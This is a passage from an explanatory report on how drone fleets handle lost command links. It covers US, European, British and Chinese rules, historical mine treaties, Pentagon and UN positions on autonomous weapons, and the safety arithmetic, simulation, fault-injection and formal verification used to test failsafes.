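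Sources differ on what the draft allows. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, a trade commentary, argues that the draft lets one supervisor oversee a whole automated fleet in some cases but only a single drone in others. That is hard to reconcile with the general test in Nilsson's summary. If the final rule does contain both limits, a power-line company's staffing could depend far more on the type of permit it holds than on how well its drones handle an outage.

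Drone industry groups also object to losing manual control, warning that coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems and could no longer fly the aircraft directly (DLA Piper, 2025). High-level commands suit an operator with twenty drones, who can't steer them all by hand. The objection matters more when the automation has failed. A fleet without a hand controller like the one the Melbourne crew kept for such cases needs another independent way to bring a drone down.

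### Who gives way to a silent drone?

Part 108 would also change who gives way to whom. Drones would have to yield to aircraft that broadcast their position electronically. Under certain conditions, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast would have to yield to drones, but Ryan lists exceptions near airports and heliports, in the busiest controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas.

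Daleo reports in FLYING that pilots' groups fear this raises the risk to crewed aircraft. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid all aircraft, whether or not those aircraft broadcast their position. A lost link strengthens AOPA's case because nobody on the ground can move the drone out of the way, and the pilot of a small aeroplane may not see it in time to yield. Only the drone's own sensors can then prevent a collision, so they need to detect aircraft that broadcast nothing.

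In January 2026, the FAA reopened public comment on these provisions of its proposed rule, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. AOPA had asked for a revised proposal before any final rule.

### Reports that could fill a gap

The proposal could help supply the missing failure rates. Operators would record each flight, including its duration and path, according to Crowell & Moring. They would report flight data, unplanned landings, loss of control, security breaches, failures of automated data services and property damage above $500. Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone* also describes a duty to report any cybersecurity incident that causes the operator to lose control of the aircraft.

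With flight hours and incident reports from the same operators, the FAA could begin to calculate how often drones fail. It might still miss link losses that end without an unplanned landing or damage. For example, if a drone loses contact behind a hill, hovers for a minute and resumes with the operator's approval, the link loss could go unreported unless the definition of "loss of control" covers it.

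### European and British rules

In the European Union, Regulation 2019/945 sets technical requirements for drones by class. Drones in classes C1 to C3, which cover most ready-made models up to 25 kilograms, must have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link or end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on people in the air and on the ground. The manufacturer may choose the method.

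Two further classes, C5 and C6, are for riskier flights over ground that the operator controls. Drones in these classes must alert the pilot when the link is likely to fail and again when it has failed. The first alert lets the operator stop the drone before it loses the link, for example by flying behind a hill.

Drones in these two classes also need a way to end the flight that is independent of the automatic flight control system. When triggered, it must force the drone down and prevent it from moving horizontally under power. In C6, the class for flights beyond the pilot's sight, it must also be independent of the system that keeps the drone inside its programmed boundaries, so one software fault should not disable both. However, the pilot's command to end the flight must still reach the drone.

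European rules for common operations are mostly written for one pilot flying one drone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency publishes ready-made risk assessments that operators can adopt instead of writing their own. The standard conditions let a pilot fly only one drone at a time, require the pilot to be able to keep control except when the link is lost, and forbid handing the drone to another control unit. A fleet operator can't meet those conditions, so it has to make a fuller case for approval.

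That fuller case normally uses SORA, the risk assessment behind PX4's two boundaries. SORA's containment requirements concern what a drone could reach if it flew beyond the approved volume and its surrounding buffer. In version 2.5, the neighbouring area to consider extends as far as the drone can fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35. If the power-line drones have a top speed of 20 metres per second, they can fly 3.6 kilometres in three minutes, so the 5-kilometre minimum applies. A Hummingbird at 68 knots would fly 6.3 kilometres in the same time.

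The more people in that area, the stronger the containment must be. In the stricter forms, no single failure of the drone or a supporting system may carry the drone past the buffer. An operator might meet this requirement with a termination system that has its own power and doesn't depend on the autopilot. Containment protects the village beyond the power line, but it doesn't keep two drones apart if both stay inside the buffer.

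The UK has used its own version of SORA since April 2025 and kept a class system derived from the European one. The UK regulator's consultation on command links, cited earlier, gives more detail on what makes a link reliable, including the shared network it depends on.

### How China treats swarms

China's interim regulations on uncrewed aircraft, in force since 1 January 2024, let small drones fly in designated airspace without an application for each flight. This exemption doesn't cover swarm flights or "distributed operation", in which several stations or terminals share control of the drones. It also excludes flights relayed through mobile base stations or the internet. The power-line fleet sends its commands over the mobile network, so it could need approval for that reason even if the drones never coordinated with one another.

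The application must describe the emergency procedures, which gives the authorities a chance to ask what the whole group will do after an outage. A mandatory national standard, GB 42590-2023, also sets requirements for each aircraft, including emergency handling, electronic fences and data link protection. The combination is sensible because flight approval can address shared landing sites while the product standard covers each drone's own failsafe. Its effect depends on what the authorities ask for in practice.

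### Does any civil rule cover re-tasking?

None of these civil requirements sets conditions for reassigning a task from a drone that has lost contact to another drone. They cover how an aircraft responds to a lost link, the area it may reach, the people in charge, or permission for the flight as a whole. An operator could meet the Hummingbird criteria for every aircraft and still send drone 13 to pylon 14 while drone 12 is circling that pylon.

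Part 108 comes closest to addressing this problem with strategic deconfliction, the FAA's term for operators comparing planned flights and removing conflicts before the aircraft meet. If drone 13 takes over a pylon, its route changes, and its operator may have to check the new route against other traffic. That check would protect drone 12 only if the system still treated drone 12's old plan as active.

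The proposal also leaves open who is responsible for the swap. According to Nilsson, only people the operator has qualified and authorised may direct flights. If the fleet's software reassigns the pylon during an outage, no one directs that change at the time. The simplest interpretation is that the coordinator directed it in advance by approving the permission to replan, but the coordinator would then need to know what they had approved.

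A short rule could fill much of this gap. Before letting software reassign tasks, operators would have to show how the software confirms that the first drone has left the area, or how long the software waits if it can't confirm this. The 51-second countdown for drone 12 would satisfy this rule, and regulators wouldn't have to prescribe leases.

### A mine that must disarm itself

Armed forces had to deal with weapons beyond anyone's control long before they had drones. After the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 and 1905, drifting mines kept sinking merchant ships. The Hague Convention VIII of 1907 therefore banned unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. It also requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes to become harmless if they miss.

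The convention doesn't apply to drones, but its rule for drifting mines closely resembles an authority lease. Its rule for anchored mines is closer to a lost-link failsafe with no delay, because a mine must become harmless as soon as its mooring breaks.

A one-hour limit suits a drifting mine better than an armed drone. A mine drifting at 1 metre per second travels 3.6 kilometres in an hour, while a drone flying at 50 metres per second covers 180 kilometres. A useful limit for a drone therefore has to restrict area as well as time. The drone also needs to become harmless before it comes down, because landing with a live warhead would make it a hazard similar to a mine. Its permission to attack should expire while it can still fly to a place where someone can recover it.

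A later treaty, the 1996 protocol on mines to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, requires anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance to destroy themselves within 30 days. As a backup, they must also deactivate themselves when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. A drone's battery likewise limits its flight if its software fails to. But an empty flight battery doesn't necessarily disarm a warhead, which may have its own power supply or need none.

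### What the Pentagon requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets US policy on autonomy in weapons. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets a human operator has selected, and an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

The 2012 text required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they would not select and attack targets that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. This follows the principle that a drone must not gain authority when it loses contact. The drone could complete an attack that someone had ordered before the link failed, but it couldn't choose another target.

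The restriction applied to semi-autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon is already allowed to select targets while the link works, so losing the link doesn't give it any new authority. The directive controls autonomous weapons mainly by requiring senior officials to approve them before formal development and again before they enter service. Some types are exempt from this review, including certain systems that defend bases and ships under an operator's supervision, and the department can waive it for urgent military need.

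The 2023 revision also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. A drone without a link can't get that input, so it must end the attack. It can do this without a command, but the safeguard depends on someone having set the time and area tightly enough. The directive specifies neither, and a commander could lawfully intend a wide area and a long time.

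In DARPA's CODE tests, aircraft without live human direction attacked both planned and unexpected targets. If a commander had already selected a group of air defence vehicles, an attack on a vehicle in that group might count as semi-autonomous even if the vehicle was somewhere unexpected. If the aircraft chose a kind of target that nobody had selected, the 2012 rule would have barred a semi-autonomous weapon from attacking it after the link failed. DARPA's account doesn't show which kind the unexpected targets were.

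The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which allows a human to decide well before the attack. Critics would prefer that it require human control. The two standards differ most when the communication link fails, because an operator who exercised judgment an hour earlier can no longer control the drones.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for 13 years under a convention that also covers mines. On 21 November 2026, they agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. In 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws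 of war, had asked for a treaty by 2026.

Positions from the years before the agreement show how differently the text could treat a weapon that has lost contact:

| Government or group | Position | What it could mean after a lost link |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people; restrict the rest by binding rules | People must be able to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time |
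| China | Ban only "unacceptable" weapons, which meet several conditions together | One condition is that nobody can terminate the weapon once it has started |
| United States | Prefer non-binding rules based on existing law | The weapon ends an attack that it can't complete as intended |
| Russia | Rely on existing law and reject new binding rules | No new duty |

Campaigners for a binding treaty count more than 120 states that support one. Active supporters include Austria, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines. Many of these states favour a ban on weapons that can't be used lawfully and limits on all others. The limits usually cover the kinds of target, the time, the area and the number of attacks.

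Supporters argue that someone has to be able to stop an attack when circumstances change. Suppose an armed drone has permission to destroy a radar vehicle, and an ambulance pulls up beside the vehicle. An operator with a live picture can call off the attack. If a jammer has cut the link, the operator may see the ambulance through another sensor but be unable to stop the drone.

States that resist a treaty argue that the laws of war already require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to take precautions, whatever the weapon. India has called a binding instrument premature. There is also a military argument that if every weapon had to stop when it lost contact, an enemy could disarm a whole fleet with a jammer.

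The ICRC's demand for timely deactivation is the hardest to meet under jamming if deactivation means a command from a person. A weapon could serve the demand's purpose in part by losing its permission to attack unless that permission is renewed within a short, fixed time. Even that might be too slow for the ambulance, because a drone 30 seconds from its target with a 60-second permission will attack before the permission expires. The commander would have to choose a shorter permission and accept that the enemy can stop more attacks by jamming.

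Under China's condition, a ban would cover only weapons that nobody can terminate, so a manufacturer could avoid it by fitting a stop command that works in peacetime and fails under jamming. The experts could close this loophole by defining termination to include what the weapon does when no command arrives. A group of states including the US and the UK has already proposed self-destruction and self-deactivation mechanisms as possible safeguards. The 1907 convention went further by making such a mechanism a condition of using the mine.

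## How can anyone show that these safeguards work?

A stop command that fails under jamming will still pass a test run without a jammer, so evidence for a safeguard has to start from what could go wrong. Civil aviation engineers do this with a safety assessment. They list the hazards, judge how severe each one is, set a limit on how often it may occur, and work out how reliable every component must be to stay below that limit.

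### From a hazard to a target

*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* applies this method to the swarm design with a hardware-isolated safety monitor. The example is a search over thinly populated land, beyond the pilot's sight, at the fourth of SORA's six risk levels. It uses these targets:

| Hazard | Severity | Maximum rate per flight hour |
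|---|---|---|
| Several drones collide with each other or the ground | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion |
| Someone takes unauthorised control of the swarm | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion |
| One drone crashes out of control | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| The command link is lost | Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| The swarm fails to find its search target | Minor | 1 in 1,000 |

A single crash counts as hazardous even where few people live, because an out-of-control drone could leave its area, enter civil airspace or hit other drones in the fleet before crashing.

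The target for the command link makes more sense as a limit on link losses that the failsafe doesn't handle than as a limit on all losses. On the bursty link in the earlier calculation, a ten-miss rule produced about three declared losses per drone-hour, which is 300,000 times the limit.

The targets then set requirements for each component. Every function gets a design assurance level, from A (the strictest) to E, which determines how rigorously its developers must build and check it. The safety monitor must meet level B. The flight computers need only level C because there are two of them, and the swarm planner needs level D because the monitor can block its commands.

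### How many faults may the monitor miss?

The failure-rate model has three states. A drone starts in the nominal state. If a fault occurs and the monitor catches it, the drone moves to a degraded state, in which it still flies under control. If the monitor misses the fault, the drone crashes. An undetected failure of the monitor's own hardware also counts as a crash. The crash rate is then approximately

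flight-computer fault rate × (1 − *C*) + monitor failure rate

where *C* is the monitor's coverage, the share of flight-critical faults it catches. The model assumes one flight-computer fault in 10,000 hours and one undetected monitor failure in 100 million hours. To stay below one crash in 10 million hours,

0.0001 × (1 − *C*) + 0.00000001 < 0.0000001

so *C* must be above 0.9991. The monitor must catch more than 99.91% of flight-critical faults, which means missing fewer than 9 in 10,000.

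Neither rate comes from measurements of this design. Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues call the flight-computer rate a conservative estimate and the monitor rate a design requirement. They recalculate the answer for other flight-computer rates, and the remaining rows below apply their formula to further assumptions:

| Assumption | Coverage the monitor needs |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 99.91% |
| Flight-computer faults are ten times rarer | 99.1% |
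| Flight-computer faults are ten times as common | 99.991% |
| Six motors, each failing once in 10,000 hours, also count | 99.987% |
| The monitor's hardware fails five times as often | 99.95% |
| The monitor's hardware fails ten times as often | No coverage is enough |
| One flight-computer fault in 1,000 also disables the monitor | No coverage is enough |

The shared fault in the last row is the most worrying because something as ordinary as a shared power supply can cause it. If the flight computer has one fault in 10,000 hours, and one in 1,000 of those faults also disables the monitor, these shared faults alone cause one crash in 10 million hours. Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues acknowledge that shared power or clock lines could break their assumption of independence.

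The model also leaves out lost links because the monitor is expected to send the drone home. But a return can fail, as the Fire Scout incident showed. Suppose a drone loses its link once in 100 flight hours, and one return in 1,000 ends in an uncontrolled crash. That gives one crash in 100,000 flight hours, a hundred times the target rate. Even if nothing else ever failed, fewer than one return in 100,000 could end in such a crash if the drone were to meet the target.

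The framework also omits the risk that a second fault brings down a degraded drone during a ten-minute flight home. This risk is small enough to ignore. Faults occur once in 10,000 flight hours, and the chance of a second fault on the way home is 0.000017, so the combined rate is about 1.7 crashes per billion flight hours. The framework gives a different reason for the omission, which is that 0.000017 is lower than the target. It is actually the larger number, and the two can't be compared directly because 0.000017 is a probability per caught fault, while the target is a rate per flight hour.

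### Why flying alone cannot prove the target

Operators can check a crash rate by flying the drones and counting crashes. If the true rate is *r* per hour, the chance of flying *T* hours without a crash is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. Operators therefore need about 3 ÷ *r* hours without a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below *r*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

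Showing with 95% confidence that drones crash no more than once in 10 million flight hours would require about 30 million flight hours without a crash. A hundred drones flying ten hours a day would log 365,000 hours a year, so the test would take about 82 years. A single crash in that time would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours, or 130 years. The drones would also have to keep the same software throughout, since an update could introduce a new fault.

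A year without a crash is weak evidence that a fleet meets its target crash rate, because a fleet with ten times that rate would still have a 69% chance of flying the year's 365,000 hours without a crash.

Testers can gather much stronger evidence by causing the dangerous event on purpose. To show that the monitor misses fewer than 9 faults in 10,000, they need to inject about 3,300 faults without a miss, which is feasible in a laboratory. However, the injected faults have to be a fair sample of the faults that occur in service, and nobody has a complete list of those.

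The same approach works for lost links. If testers deliberately cut contact with each of a hundred drones once a day, a month without a failure shows that the stored response fails less than once in 1,000 times. Showing that it fails less than once in 100,000 times would take about eight years without a failure.

### Simulating the decision and the flight

Testers can check the failsafe logic before any drone flies. PX4's *Failsafe State Machine Simulation* runs the autopilot's own decision code in a web browser. The user enters the fleet's settings, toggles conditions such as a lost link or an invalid position, and sees which action the autopilot selects, including any delay before it. The online version follows the latest code, so operators of a fleet on older software should run the tool locally with their fleet's version.

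The tool simulates only the drone's decision, so it can't show whether the drone has enough battery to get home or meets another drone on the way. Testing those things requires a simulator that also models the aircraft and its surroundings, but that simulator's default settings can hide a failure. PX4's *Simulate Failsafes* warns that some failsafes are off by default in pure software simulation. In an older copy of the page, PX4 adds that the simulated battery normally stops draining at 50%. A simulated drone could therefore pass a test by hovering through an hour-long outage, when a real one would have run out of power and fallen. Simulations that include the real flight controller use its normal settings.

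### Injecting faults and cutting links

Fault injection makes a component fail, or appear to fail, while the rest of the system runs normally. PX4's *System Failure Injection* lists faults that users can trigger in simulation and on real hardware. A motion sensor can stop sending data, get stuck on one reading, output noise, or drift. A motor can stop with or without a failure signal reaching the autopilot.

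Two of the limits matter for lost-link tests. First, the autopilot sometimes accepts a command to inject a fault that the simulator can't apply, so a drone may pass because nothing failed. Testers should confirm in the log that the fault took effect. Second, the "wrong" setting for satellite navigation doesn't change the reported position. It can imitate a poor signal or a jamming warning, but not the spoofing example's false position 300 metres to the east.

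PX4 no longer simulates loss of the link itself. Its manual for version 1.17 shows how to inject a lost hand-controller signal, but the current version rejects that command and the equivalent one for the data link. Testers have to actually break the connection by switching off a radio or blocking network traffic. DroneUp's *Simulator Failure Injection*, an engineering record from a drone delivery company, describes a program that blocks the traffic in simulation. It notes that software running in a separate virtual network keeps its own firewall rules and can stay connected, so a tester may wrongly believe the drone is isolated.

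Test results also depend on where the link is cut. Unplugging the drone's radio stops communication in both directions at once, so a downlink failure, a gateway failure and a frozen screen at the operator's station each need a separate test.

### What formal verification can prove

Tests cover only some of the possible situations, while formal verification uses mathematics to check every situation in a model of the software. The *SETSS2025 RoboSim Tutorial*, which uses a drone as its example, starts with a hazard analysis, identifies the safety functions the drone needs, and models each one as a state machine for rigorous verification.

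The lease rule is simple enough to check exhaustively. Suppose its model records whether the link works, whether the lease is valid, whether the operator has ordered a hold, and which of four actions the drone is performing. The model then has 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 possible states, and software can check that no sequence of events leads to a drone working on a pylon without a valid lease.

The proof covers only the model, so a programming mistake or a slow clock that the model omits can still make the rule fail. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) describes formal methods as impractical for a whole drone system that keeps changing, and limits them to well-defined components. A fleet designer could reasonably prove the monitor and the lease rule correct and test everything else.

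### Bugs in the failsafes themselves

Researchers have found many mistakes in autopilot software, including some in its failsafes. In *Avis*, Taylor, Chen and colleagues (2021) made simulated sensors fail just as the autopilot changed flight modes, and found ten previously unknown bugs, six in ArduPilot and four in PX4. In one, the motion sensors failed during the last two metres of a landing. ArduPilot started to return home when finishing the landing would have been safer. It relied on satellite height readings that were too imprecise so close to the ground, and the drone crashed.

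Taylor and colleagues also tested their method on known bugs. One appeared only when two faults coincided. PX4 could handle a lost position or a low battery alone, but a drone with both flew away.

The timing of a command can matter as much as the fault. Chambers and colleagues tested Drone Response, the multi-drone search-and-rescue software their group at the University of Notre Dame develops, in 11,160 simulated flights, changing modes and triggering failsafes at different times. In one series, a pilot tried to take manual control during takeoff. Every attempt in the first second failed, as did 65% of those between one and five seconds, but all later attempts succeeded. A single test six seconds after launch would therefore have missed the problem.

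In all, 77 flights failed in 11 different ways. Eight of these were real faults, and the other three came from mistakes in the test's pass criteria. The developers had found only one of the eight faults in 18 months of normal work, including thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. When the team tried six of the faults on a real six-motor drone, four recurred, including an ignored landing command and an ignored return. In another, the drone switched back and forth between two modes until the pilot rescued it. Both faults that didn't recur involved geofences, so simulated geofence results particularly need checking in flight.

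In *Mission (Im)Possible*, language models read the code behind each command and proposed 428 possible flaws. Of these, 193 were suitable for simulation, so the models wrote tests for them and examined the flight logs. Two experts then checked the results, leaving 105 real flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot, eight of them in how the software enforces safeguards.

One of the 105 directly affects emergency stops. After a pause command, PX4 could report hold mode while the drone kept flying to its next waypoint, so an operator should judge a stop by the drone's position rather than the mode on the screen. In another case, the operator moved the home point into a no-fly zone during a flight, and a later return took the drone there.

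Other searches had similar success. *ADGFuzz* (2026) looked for faulty value assignments in the software of three kinds of robotic vehicle. *RouthSearch* (2025) varied the flight controller's settings and found bugs in ArduPilot's brake and return modes. Brake mode is supposed to stop the drone as soon as possible, but the drone circled endlessly.

How much of this developers have repaired is less clear:

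| Search | Flaws found | Reported response from developers |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 10 | Confirmed 2 |
| Chambers and colleagues | 8 | Had independently fixed 1 |
| *Mission (Im)Possible* | 105 | None reported |
| *ADGFuzz* | 87, of which 78 were new | Confirmed 16 for fixing |
| *RouthSearch* | Several | Acknowledged the bug reported to them |

Whether a bug was confirmed doesn't show whether it is still in the software. For instance, *Mission (Im)Possible* found that PX4 didn't reliably recheck a loaded mission after the operator uploaded a new no-fly zone. According to the current PX4 manual, uploading a geofence plan does trigger a recheck, but that statement may reflect a fix or only describe the intended behaviour. An operator can find out by repeating the published test on the software version the fleet flies.

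### A test matrix for twenty drones

Each test needs a pass criterion that software can check. "The drone responds safely" is too vague. PGFuzz, a testing tool developed by Kim, Ozmen and colleagues, compares a vehicle's behaviour with written safety policies. *SAFLITE* (2024) gives an example of such a policy: the failsafe must start within a set number of seconds after the drone detects a satellite navigation failure.

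The matrix below is a synthesis for the power-line fleet, using the settings from the earlier examples: a 10-second timeout, 25 seconds of hovering before the return, and 30-second task leases. A brief outage lasts 5 seconds and a long one lasts 10 minutes. "No position" means the drone has no usable position estimate from any source.

| Silent | Outage | Navigation | The fleet passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
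| One drone | Brief | Working | The drone continues its task and starts no failsafe |
| One drone | Long | Working | It turns home on time and lands on its own pad with its reserve intact, and no replacement enters before it has left |
| One drone | Brief | No position | It starts its position-loss response on time and reports the fault when contact returns |
| One drone | Long | No position | It comes down inside the area kept clear for it, without attempting a return |
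| All twenty | Brief | Working | No drone starts a failsafe or changes its task |
| All twenty | Long | Working | All land with their reserves intact, never closer than 10 metres in the air and never two on one pad |
| All twenty | Brief | No position | Every drone starts its position-loss response, and none collide |
| All twenty | Long | No position | All come down on cleared ground, and none takes off again when the signals return |
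| One drone, with a hold sent during the outage | 20 seconds | Working | The console shows the hold as unconfirmed until the drone replies, and the drone's position then stays fixed |
| All twenty, with a hold and a landing order sent during the outage | 20 seconds | Working | Every drone obeys the hold on reconnecting, and the landing order expires unused |
| All twenty; fourteen reconnect, then four, and two stay silent | 1 to 10 minutes | Working | No drone resumes work without approval, no two take the same pylon, and the map marks the two silent positions as old |
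| One drone that can receive but not transmit | Long | Working | It detects the broken downlink and leaves, and the server admits no replacement until then |

Checking the settings against this matrix reveals a mistake. The 51-second countdown for a replacement is long enough only if a silent drone starts to leave when its lease expires, at most 31 seconds after the last renewal. If the drone relies on PX4's link-loss settings alone, it turns for home after 35 seconds and needs another 20 to clear the area, so it would leave the area four seconds after drone 13 had permission to enter. Cutting the hover from 25 seconds to 20 would solve this, and the designer can make that change before the first flight.

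The reconnection tests should include someone using the controls during the outage. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* describes how a fixed-wing drone continues its failsafe action after the hand controller reconnects, unless someone moved the mode switch while the signal was lost. In that case, the drone enters the newly selected mode as soon as it reconnects. A pilot who flicked through the modes trying to regain control could therefore accidentally end the drone's return flight.

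The rule of three means that 30 runs of a test without a failure support a failure rate below about 10%, and 300 support a rate below 1%. Running all twelve tests 300 times makes 3,600 runs. Chambers and colleagues completed about 45 simulated flights an hour on one computer. At that rate, the runs would take 80 hours, although simulating twenty drones at once would take longer. The runs have to differ in wind, starting positions and the moment of failure, because repeating an identical flight adds almost no evidence.

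Real flights should begin with one drone over empty ground, then a few drones spaced far apart, then the whole fleet. Tests in which the drones have no position data are the most dangerous to run with twenty real aircraft, so most of that evidence may have to come from simulation. Switching off the gateway is a safer way to cut communication than using a jammer, which could affect other people's radios. A safety pilot needs a separate link that the test doesn't cut, as the pilot who rescued the Notre Dame drone had.

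Testers should record successful runs as carefully as failures. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes a system that lets language models command drones, and reports both what its tests showed and what remains unverified. The system's geofence refused every forbidden command in the 62 trials that produced one. By the rule of three, this supports a failure rate below about 5% per trial. The operator also tests the link-loss failsafes before each flight, but the recorded campaign doesn't include those tests, so they don't add to the trial count.
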